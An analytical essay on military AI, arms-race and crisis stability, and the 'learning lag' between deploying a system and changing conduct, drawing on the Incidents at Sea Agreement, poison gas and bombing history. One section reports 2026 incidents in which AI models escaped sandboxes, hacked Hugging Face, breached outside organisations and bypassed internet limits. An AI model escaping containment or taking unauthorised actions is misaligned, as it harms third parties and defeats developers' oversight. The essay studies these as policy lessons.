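# Learning Lags and the Stability of Military AI Deployments in Arms Races

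## Military AI, arms races and stability

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise requires human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, planning fuel deliveries, steering a drone or warning of an attack. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, dates an early American program for planning military transport to the late 1980s. AI became a strategic priority only in 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into its intelligence work and China published a national AI plan. Armed forces have since used AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

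The danger of military AI software depends a good deal on where it sits between the sensor and the decision. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes targets or actions to a human, who decides. In Maven, for example, neural networks mark apparent targets in surveillance images, and a person decides what happens next.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had such weapons for decades. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described one to Luisa Rodriguez in an interview recorded in October 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The crew of an American warship can switch its missile defences into an automatic mode. The system then detects incoming missiles and fires at them on its own, because several may arrive at once and nobody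 could approve each shot in time.

Software can also feed information into nuclear warning and command, the arrangements by which a government learns that it is under attack and orders a response. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as blood-bank stocks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. Because KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports, they supplied bogus data. A modern version would have better algorithms, but there would still be no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train it on and no good way to check whether an estimate of, say, 70 per cent was accurate.

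The difference between AI that advises and AI that acts is smaller in practice than in theory. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is exercising little judgment.

### Deterrence, and two ways to be stable

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by ensuring that it would lose more than it could gain. Between nuclear powers, this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missiles on submarines that nobody can find provide this capability. A government that has only bombers on a single known airfield lacks it and will feel some pressure to use them before it loses them.

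In a security dilemma, what makes one state safer can make another less safe. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes this idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis and adds Charles Glaser's point that a rival's loss of security isn't bad in itself, since it may make the rival more cautious. The problem arises when the rival arms in response and both states end up where they began, or worse off. In the First World War, for example, Germany pursued poison gas partly from fear of French work on gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides without much military advantage to either.

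Scharre thinks competition over speed could follow the same pattern. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors delegated decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Something similar has already happened in stock markets, where trading programs react in milliseconds and there are occasional "flash crashes" in which prices swing sharply for no good reason. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. They can do this because a regulator can force every trader to accept the halt, but states at war have no regulator.

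Strategists use "stability" for two conditions, and one can hold without the other. Arms-race stability means that neither rival gains by building up its arms further. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, each missile carries 10 warheads, and two warheads reliably destroy one silo. Whichever state fires first can destroy the other's entire force with 200 warheads, carried by 20 missiles, and have 80 missiles left. If one state builds 50 more of these missiles, its rival needs 30 missiles to destroy them all, and still wins by firing first. As long as both states can build only silo-based missiles, building more gives neither an advantage, so the rivalry has arms-race stability. But it is very dangerous in a crisis, because each state can disarm the other by firing first.

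When two states keep their missiles on submarines that nobody can find, neither can disarm the other, so neither gains by striking first. Yet each may keep adding interceptors to stop some of the other's missiles, and more missiles to get past the other's interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union both had missile submarines for most of the Cold War and still kept building weapons.

AI could increase or reduce stability. Scharre points out in the interview that governments can count each other's aircraft and tanks but can't assess the quality of each other's software in the same way. Two governments may each believe that their own drone swarm would win, and they have no good way to find out short of fighting. On the other hand, better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder to prepare. American intelligence watched Russia prepare to invade Ukraine and shared what it saw with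 European allies.

### How a conflict escalates

In a standoff between two navies in a strait, escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate if one government orders a strike on the other's coastal radar, knowing that the other will see it as an escalation. It is inadvertent if a deliberate act has an effect on the other side that was not foreseen, as when an admiral sends underwater drones to follow a submarine for ordinary tactical reasons and the other government concludes that somebody is hunting its nuclear deterrent. It is accidental if nobody with authority intended the act, as when a software fault makes a drone fire on a patrol boat.

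The two cases need different remedies. Testing can catch the fault in the drone, but it helps much less in the admiral's case, because those drones worked as designed.

Real cases can fit more than one category. In 1983, as Rodriguez recounts, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that the alarm was false, because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. If he had passed the warning on and his superiors had retaliated, a malfunction would have caused the launch, but they would have ordered it deliberately.

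### Is military AI an arms race?

Officials and headline writers have used the phrase "AI arms race" for years, but Scharre thinks they are wrong. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more nations at once. The growth has to come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the rivals have to be roughly comparable in strength, with policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

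Scharre grants that the United States and China are arguably the right sort of rivals for an arms race, but he argues that they spend too little on military AI for the term to apply. Bloomberg Government counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the 2020 US defence budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total, and Scharre put the share at about 1 per cent in the 2025 interview. He said officials who call AI their top priority should look at what they spend on the Joint Strike Fighter.

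He instead sees a competition over adoption. American and Chinese laboratories may be six to twelve months apart, but the US military is, by a generous estimate, five years behind the frontier in using AI, and perhaps ten, so a one-year laboratory lead gives no military advantage. The advantage goes to whichever force works out what the technology is for, as armies once had to do with the tank.

Scharre drops the label "arms race" but still thinks armed forces competing over adoption may field systems before testing them properly, and he worries that talk of a race makes this more likely. Testing can also be rushed without much pressure from a rival. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager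 blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline.

There are decent reasons to keep the label all the same. A share of the budget is not a growth rate, and growth is what Wallace measured. AI's share would be tiny in the opening years of even a frantic build-up. The Belfer Center white paper gives estimates for the whole world: $4.6 billion of military AI spending in 2022, $9.2 billion in 2023 and a forecast of $38.8 billion by 2028, which works out at about 33 per cent a year after 2023. (This isn't conclusive either. Almost any young technology grows fast from a small base, and Wallace's thresholds apply to total military spending.)

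Cheap weapons are a harder problem for Scharre's test. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* (2026), the Pentagon started a programme in December 2025 to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, an armed force could multiply its drones many times over with little effect on its total budget. Scharre notes that scholars of arms races look at rapid growth in forces as well as in spending, and counting weapons might give a quite different result.

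Officials also describe their work on military AI as a response to a rival, which is the other half of the definition of an arms race. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Senator Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the Pentagon was joining AI targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was never designed for. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, agreed that the policy needed updating, citing what adversaries could now do and what the United States had learned in Iran.

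### The 2027 budget

Scharre based his argument on budgets far smaller than the latest American request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for autonomy and AI.

| Requested for | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics for autonomous systems | 13.5 |
| Software for systems that operate together | 4.5 |
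| Operators, training and exercises | 4.3 |
| Government-owned AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Other AI projects | 0.5 |
| Total | 102.5 |

That is about 7 per cent of the total defence request of $1.45 trillion, though a fair amount of it buys things like depots and interceptors. The last three lines alone come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 per cent. Both shares overstate spending for a single year, because the department describes the drone money as a multi-year investment and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports the same of the computing infrastructure. Even so, the increase from Scharre's 1 per cent is large. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) found that funding for one office, the autonomous warfare group known as DAWG, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. It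 also found that the defence request as a whole was 42 per cent above the 2026 budget; Wallace's threshold is 10 per cent.

Only $1 billion of the money requested for DAWG was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depends on a separate $350 billion package that has stalled in Congress. Jesus Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that House Republicans offered $60 billion for defence in July and that the Senate held no vote before the November midterms. On 12 November the president was still urging senators to pass the full sum before Democrats take control in January.

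The Senate's own spending bill is much smaller, with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defences, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That $3 billion is a small fraction of the request but about thirteen times what the group received in 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that Michael also has a fallback if Congress refuses the package. The Pentagon would consider giving up some more expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. If it did, Scharre's remark about the Joint Strike Fighter would be much less convincing.

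None of this meets Wallace's definition of an arms race yet. The definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, and China publishes no budget line for military AI. It also requires the rivalry to cause the growth, but the American request includes $47 billion for munitions, after heavy use in the war with Iran, and $30 billion to repair barracks and other run-down buildings. An arms race in AI as a whole therefore remains unproven. The United States clearly intends to build up drones and other autonomous weapons at an abnormal rate, but the funding is not yet in place and there is still no good evidence about China.

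### What follows if learning comes late

Armed forces are putting AI into service faster than they can find out how it fails in war. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "slow and incomplete application of lessons" from recent battlefields to American training and doctrine, even though someone has already drawn those lessons. Will armed forces show restraint, meaning that they forgo, limit or slow a use of AI that is possible and offers some advantage, only after damaging deployments? How will deterrence and crises be affected in the meantime?

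Answering this requires history, statistics and strategic analysis. Earlier rivals did come to limit dangerous weapons, and the historical record may show whether a disaster had to come first, though the cases are few and the weapons were different. How long a rare failure can stay hidden behind a clean record is a statistical question, and the calculation is the same for cautious and reckless armies. Strategic analysis is needed because a government that has found a serious flaw in a system may still keep it in service if it expects its rival to do the same.

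## What a learning lag is

A learning lag is the time between a system's first operational use and a lasting change in how its users act, based on what that use revealed. Suppose an army starts using software that marks enemy vehicles in drone footage. Ten months later, the software mistakes a convoy of ambulances for troop carriers, and the army bombs it. If the army permanently changes its procedures in response eight months after the bombing, the learning lag is eighteen months. The ten months before the bombing count because the army was unknowingly relying on flawed software.

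The lag ends only when conduct changes. An inquiry may explain the bombing correctly within a week, but the lag continues for as long as officers go on approving strikes as before.

### From a failure to a change in conduct

Conduct changes only after a failure occurs, somebody notices it and traces it to its cause, and the user changes its rules. If the user has a rival, the change may not last unless the rival makes a similar one. Any of these steps can stall.

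A failure may take years to occur because it is rare, or because it needs conditions that don't arise in peacetime. For example, a drone can fly a thousand training sorties without encountering a jammer. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, a memo on how armed forces adopt AI, warns that exercises can make a system seem more ready than it is because they lack the stress and unpredictability of a real enemy.

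Errors can be hard to notice. A bomb destroys much of the evidence about what it hit, and if nobody visits the site, the strike may be recorded as a success. The operator is often the person best placed to catch the error, but is also affected by automation bias. The political scientist Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The people with the aid did worse, because they missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

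Tracing a failure involves deciding whether the machine or its users were at fault. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, which had the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress, an error that new software would not have fixed. Investigators also need reliable logs of what the software received and recommended, without which commanders can't diagnose their mistakes. Frequent updates make failures harder to trace. Developers of Ukraine's Delta, a system that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors, send changes to fighting units within days, so an inquiry may find the fault in a version that nobody uses any more.

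Even when the cause is known, fixing the problem requires somebody with authority to give something up, such as speed, targets or a convenient tool. Ukrainian soldiers adopted messaging apps like Telegram early on because they were easy to use. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices, warning that Russia could use it to track movements and adjust missile strikes. The ban came about two and a half years after the full-scale invasion of February 2022, and it didn't cover soldiers' own phones.

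A rival has to detect a change before matching it. The detection lag is the time before one rival observes that the other has stopped, slowed or accelerated. It could be long for software, because a drone looks the same in a satellite photograph whether its autonomous mode is on or off. The rival then has to decide whether to match the change or take advantage of it. A single army's learning lag ends when its own conduct changes for good, while the lag for two rivals together lasts until both have changed.

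These steps don't always come in order. A government can ground a type of aircraft before anyone knows why one crashed, and two governments can change their rules on the same day by signing an agreement.

### Slow adoption, Collingridge's dilemma and calibration

Armed forces have often been slow to adopt technology that worked. Kreps notes that long testing, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine kept early laser-guided bombs from wide use well after they were technically viable. This adoption delay runs from when a technology works to when forces rely on it, which is when the learning lag begins. With AI, the adoption delay has shrunk from years to months. India, for example, deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures for using it.

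One benefit of slow adoption was that long trials exposed some faults before anyone's life depended on the system. An army that skips the trials will discover those faults in war instead, so shortening the adoption delay can easily lengthen the learning lag.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what controls it needs. By the time people understand the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma concerns the cost of changing course, whereas a learning lag is a length of time. A long lag can raise that cost, but it doesn't always. The Pentagon's programme to buy cheap small drones runs for two years, so a flaw that takes three years to appear would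 be discovered only after the last delivery. The American and Soviet navies, however, harassed each other at sea for years and could still stop at almost no cost, since neither had to scrap any ships.

Horowitz models what people believe about a technology. In the automation bias period, users think the technology is better than it is. A trust gap follows, when the technology has improved but users underrate it, perhaps because of earlier accidents. More experience leads to calibration, when expectations match reality. His example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. He thinks AI threatens nuclear stability most in the automation bias period, when armed forces may rely on an algorithm for early warning or take risks in a crisis because of what they believe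 it can detect.

A learning lag will often begin in that period, but it can continue after beliefs are calibrated. A general may know exactly how often a targeting program goes wrong and keep using it because the enemy has a faster one. In a trust gap, by contrast, an army may already have changed its conduct by more than the evidence justifies. Horowitz calls the model notional, and he accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, skip the early hype and that accidents can reverse adoption.

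### Who learns, and what

*Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds new means to the same goal, from complex learning, in which it revises the goal itself. Nye drew on the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who called the two "single-loop" and "double-loop" learning. If an army bombs ambulances and then requires a second photograph before each strike, that is simple learning, whereas deciding that it should never have aimed to hit hundreds of targets a day is complex learning.

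Either kind of learning can end a learning lag. Simple learning is probably faster, because nobody has to admit that the goal was wrong, but it may leave more of the danger in place.

It also matters who has learned. An officer may know that a program fails in fog, but if she moves to another post and the manual stays the same, the next officer will have to find out again. Organisational learning puts the lesson into manuals, training and orders, so it can remain after she leaves. The people in power also need to have learned it, because a colonel who draws the right conclusion can do little if the minister has drawn a different one.

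Learning is shared when rivals reach the same conclusion. Shared learning bears most directly on arms races, because when only one side has learned a lesson, the other may see that as an opportunity. Learning from a rival is different, and it can make a deployment more acceptable instead of leading to restraint. Nye reports that the US Air Force decided it might be safe enough to base rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after it saw the Soviet Union doing so.

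### Collisions at sea, 1967 to 1972

During the 1960s the Soviet Union acquired a navy that could operate far from home, and its ships and aircraft began meeting American ones all over the world. Crews flew low over each other's ships, staged mock attacks and "shouldered" rival vessels (manoeuvred against them to make them turn away). Because this was a practice rather than a machine, it is hard to say when the learning lag began. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, refers to nearly a decade of dangerous incidents by the late 1960s.

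On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer while screening an aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan. The next day it collided with another. Both governments noticed at once and protested, but they had much more trouble tracing the cause. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) describes this difficulty. Admiral Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, argued that two collisions so close together in clear weather could only be malicious. The American senator John Tower blamed either a very stupid Soviet captain or a deliberate attempt to cause an incident. The US Navy had the wrong name for the first Soviet ship, and that ship's commander did not publish his account until 2005.

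The two navies never had to settle who was to blame. It was enough to see that ships manoeuvring this close together would go on colliding unless both sides followed some rules. The United States proposed talks in April 1968, according to Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, or in March, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. In the meantime a Soviet bomber had crashed while making close passes of an American carrier, killing everyone on board, and there had been another serious collision. The bomber crash can't explain the American offer, because it happened in late May 1968, after the offer. (Pedrozo puts the Walker collisions in the same month, which is a year too late.)

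The delay continued after the two sides agreed to talk. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (February 1971) ordered a study of the issues, the likely Soviet positions and the possible American proposals. After a first round in Moscow that October, the Soviet side wanted another round that would cover encounters between aircraft, which the American negotiators had no authority to discuss. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, recommended another study, partly to ensure that an agreement protected American operations and intelligence-gathering. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff needed only two sessions of nine days each for the talks themselves.

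| Event | Date | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Walker collides with two Soviet destroyers | May 1967 | |
| United States proposes talks | April 1968 | 11 months |
| Soviet Union accepts | November 1970 | 31 months |
| Both sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | 18 months |
| Incidents fall from 100 to 40 a year | About 1974 | About 2 years |

Under the agreement, ships had to stay clear of each other's formations, and neither side could stage mock attacks or shine lights on the other's bridges. The two navies would report incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them. The agreement is a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that reduces misreading between rivals without limiting their arms.

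The signing counts as the end of the lag because the crews changed their behavior afterward. Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, and that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident between them. The lag was five to seven years measured from the Walker collisions, and well over ten measured from the beginning of the harassment.

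Better relations in the early 1970s could explain part of the improvement, since Nixon and Brezhnev signed several other agreements at the same summit. But the rules held up fairly well after relations soured. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted eight Soviet violations around one ship, the Harlan County. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the Americans were in Moscow for it two weeks later. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The US Navy also changed how its own aircraft approached Soviet bombers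 after the Soviets complained.

Later that year Soviet ships hampered the search for a Korean airliner that Soviet forces had shot down. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the Americans protested under the agreement and the harassment ended. The two navies had taken years to learn the first lesson, but once they had a standing channel, they could deal with later problems in a year or less.

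This was simple learning in Nye's sense. Both navies kept following each other, but more carefully. The rules excluded encounters between submarines, at American insistence. Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues that each government cared more about its own strategic and tactical interests than about the danger they shared, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. Zhang seems right about the motives, but reducing collisions between armed ships is worthwhile even if the tension stays the same.

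### The AI companies' pauses in 2026

AI companies provide a much faster case, though it is only a rough parallel because it concerns training and testing rather than military operations. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. OpenAI says it held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release of its new model, Astra, was delayed by "a certain number of weeks".

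Its rival Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. The company also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that part of that training was still paused when the rest resumed.

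Anthropic seems to have taken longest to notice the problem. Its models' breaches of three organizations during cybersecurity tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. By the end of August, the company had blamed poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It resumed outside testing before it had finished investigating.

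Both firms acted within weeks of identifying the problem, largely because each owned the system, controlled the rules and needed nobody else's consent. The navies did not have that freedom, and their agreement came 60 months after the Walker collisions and 49 months after the United States proposed talks.

The AI companies haven't solved that part either. Each paused after its own incidents, but neither pause bound the other firm. Anthropic had promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It now supports a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing development.

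A few weeks is also too short an estimate of the learning lag. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the limits on its internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI announced another pause. OpenAI had quickly changed its conduct in response to the July incident, but the changes did not prevent another containment failure two months later.

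### Hard cases

A military that learns the wrong lesson can change its conduct without ending the lag. After the Walker collisions, Senator Tower wanted the Pentagon to restudy its plans in case it had to use force. If the US Navy had concluded that its captains should shoulder Soviet ships harder, its conduct would have changed, perhaps for good. But the lag would have continued, because the collisions had revealed the danger of manoeuvring so close together. Deciding whether a lag has ended requires judging what the use revealed, which is much easier decades later. For systems now in service, an observer can date a change in conduct but may well be wrong about whether it ended the lag.

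A lesson can also be too broad. Horowitz worries that early AI accidents will turn bureaucracies against the technology as a whole. If an army responds to the bombed ambulances by banning its supply-planning software along with its targeting software, it has ended the lag for targeting but has learned nothing about supply.

Lessons can be forgotten, so a change must last for some time to count as learning. A sensible test is whether it outlives the people who introduced it and survives at least one occasion when breaking the rules was tempting. The Incidents at Sea Agreement passes this test, though not perfectly. In 2016 Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the American destroyer Donald Cook. Winkler called such episodes rare hiccups in a 44-year record. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, was more worried and suggested that the two countries set minimum distances.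 Moscow had wanted these since the original talks, but the US Navy had always opposed them. The two navies were still meeting to review violations in 2017.

The lesson did not carry over well to China. The United States and China signed an agreement in 1998 to consult on safety at sea, but three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. Pedrozo nevertheless opposes copying the Soviet agreement, partly because most Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from ships and aircraft of civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not cover.

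Finally, a contractor may fix the software while its users change nothing. Suppose an update stops the program confusing ambulances with troop carriers, and the army then uses it on more fronts than before. If the officers still approve whatever the program proposes, the lag continues. If they also begin inspecting a sample of strike sites and keeping proper logs, that change in conduct ends the lag, even if they keep every existing use of the software. Restraint can also come without a failure to learn from. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down that summer. One was the Hugging Face incident, and the other was early evidence of how good Astra, which had taken no part in the attack, might be at hacking.

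## Whether restraint needs costly use first

OpenAI held Astra back partly on early evidence of danger, but a pessimist about military AI will doubt that armed forces would do the same with a useful weapon. The pessimist's argument has three premises:

1. A state restrains its use of a weapon only once it is convinced that using the weapon costs more than it gains.
2. Only operational use can convince it.
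3. While rivals compete, neither will forgo the weapon before that.

So restraint comes only after costly use. The first two premises are enough to rule out restraint before use. With the third, it also follows that the use will happen, because nobody will hold off in the meantime.

Costly use could be necessary for restraint, sufficient for it, or merely helpful, and these claims are easily confused. If it is necessary, negotiating over a weapon that nobody has fielded is futile. If it is sufficient, restraint will follow a disaster even without diplomacy. If it merely helps, early talks may succeed and some disasters may not lead to restraint. The pessimist needs only the claim that costly use is necessary, and one clear case of lasting restraint without it would refute that. Whether it helps is harder to test, because that means comparing success rates, and there are few good historical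 cases.

### Poison gas, 1899 to 1945

Gas fits the pessimist's argument better than any other weapon. At The Hague in 1899, European governments agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, though nobody had developed such shells yet. Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, objected that nobody could prove a weapon inhumane before it existed. His objection is close to the premise that governments are convinced to restrain a weapon only after it has been used.

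The ban failed in the first big war. In October 1914, Germany fired 3,000 chemical irritant shells at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the gas liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it into the French lines, where it killed or injured about 6,000 men. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the ban covered only projectiles. A few months later, Britain released chlorine at Loos, and some of it blew back over British troops. By the end of the war, the two sides had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells.

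Governments banned gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and this time the ban largely held between the major European powers. They entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas, and Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded. The United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Yet Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union made no significant use of it against each other's forces, even while bombers were destroying whole cities. If the protocol marks the end of the learning lag, the lag lasted about ten years.

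The horror of gas was obvious within minutes at Ypres, and Britain responded by acquiring gas weapons of its own. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, emphasises effectiveness rather than horror. The war had shown that gas didn't win wars, and governments quickly agreed to a qualified ban. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and few of its victims had proper protective gear. The experience lowered the estimate of what gas could gain at least as much as it raised the estimate of the harm it would do, so "disappointing use" would describe this case better than "costly use".

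Disappointment with gas wasn't enough to produce restraint. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out that gas still has some military value because the mere threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. They think fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint, and the exceptions support them. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, and neither victim could reply in kind. Iraq used gas in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s. All four countries used it after the lesson of the First World War was available to everyone.

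Some people who had lived through that war drew the opposite lesson. Amos Fries, who headed the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought civilised nations should not hesitate to use gas, which he considered as sporting as a machine gun. The 1899 ban failed to prevent the use of gas in the war, but it may have contributed to later restraint. Richard Price, a political scientist, argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the norm against gas survived the war because governments had already made gas a matter of law. If he is right, the experience of gas in the war does not fully explain the restraint that followed.

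### Submarines and bombers

Use can also convince governments that a weapon is worth its drawbacks. Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, and the other delegates voted it down, although many thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts. The law of the sea already required a warship to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and to get its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and has no room for another ship's crew.

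German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at the start of the First World War. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and on 7 May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests persuaded Germany to restrain its commanders for a while. In January 1917 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships without warning, and in April the United States declared war, partly in response.

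Governments reaffirmed the old rules limiting submarine attacks on merchant ships in 1930 and again in 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow them, but he loosened the order within weeks. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, yet it ordered the same against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The First World War had shown that submarines could kill civilians and bring in neutral countries, but also that they could come close to cutting off an island's supplies. In 1941, the chance to cut off Japan's supplies mattered more than those risks.

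Bombing from the air also began with a ban, when the 1899 conference prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 flying machines looked more promising, and Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had all joined the first ban, did not ratify its renewal. An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane over Libya in 1911. During the First World War, German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain. They did little military damage but terrified Londoners. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to material. He seems to have had no evidence for the figure, and the much heavier raids of the next war did not break civilian morale in Britain or Germany.

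British governments between the wars therefore believed that bombing cities was dreadful but might well work. They pressed for a ban at the disarmament conference of the early 1930s but also built a bomber force. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city was defended, but at first it held back against Britain, which could retaliate.

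That restraint wore away in steps, and an accident set off the last round of escalation. German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam in May 1940, but Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began attacking industrial targets in Germany with bombers too inaccurate to spare the cities around them. On 24 August, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler publicly promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

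The same governments refrained from using gas in the same war. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this was because "no gas" is a simple rule that both sides can arrive at without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises questions about where, when and against whom. Bombing only military targets was a more complicated rule. Crews who could barely find a city at night had to hit the right part of it, and the people being bombed could not tell a mistake from a change of policy. Leaders could also keep gas locked in central stores, whereas they had to send bombers out every night.

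### Learning from somebody else's war

Even if restraint requires costly use first, as the pessimist argues, each army may not have to suffer the losses itself. If armies can learn from each other's losses, one serious AI failure anywhere would benefit them all. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905 gives reason to doubt that armies learn this way.

European armies sent observers to Manchuria, where they watched trenches, barbed wire and machine guns stop one infantry attack after another. Japan lost some 60,000 men killed and wounded at Port Arthur, but it took the fortress and won the war largely by attacking. Many officers concluded that troops with enough spirit could get through modern fire if their commanders accepted the losses. French regulations of 1913 stated that the offensive was the only law in the conduct of operations. On 22 August 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers were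 killed in a single day.

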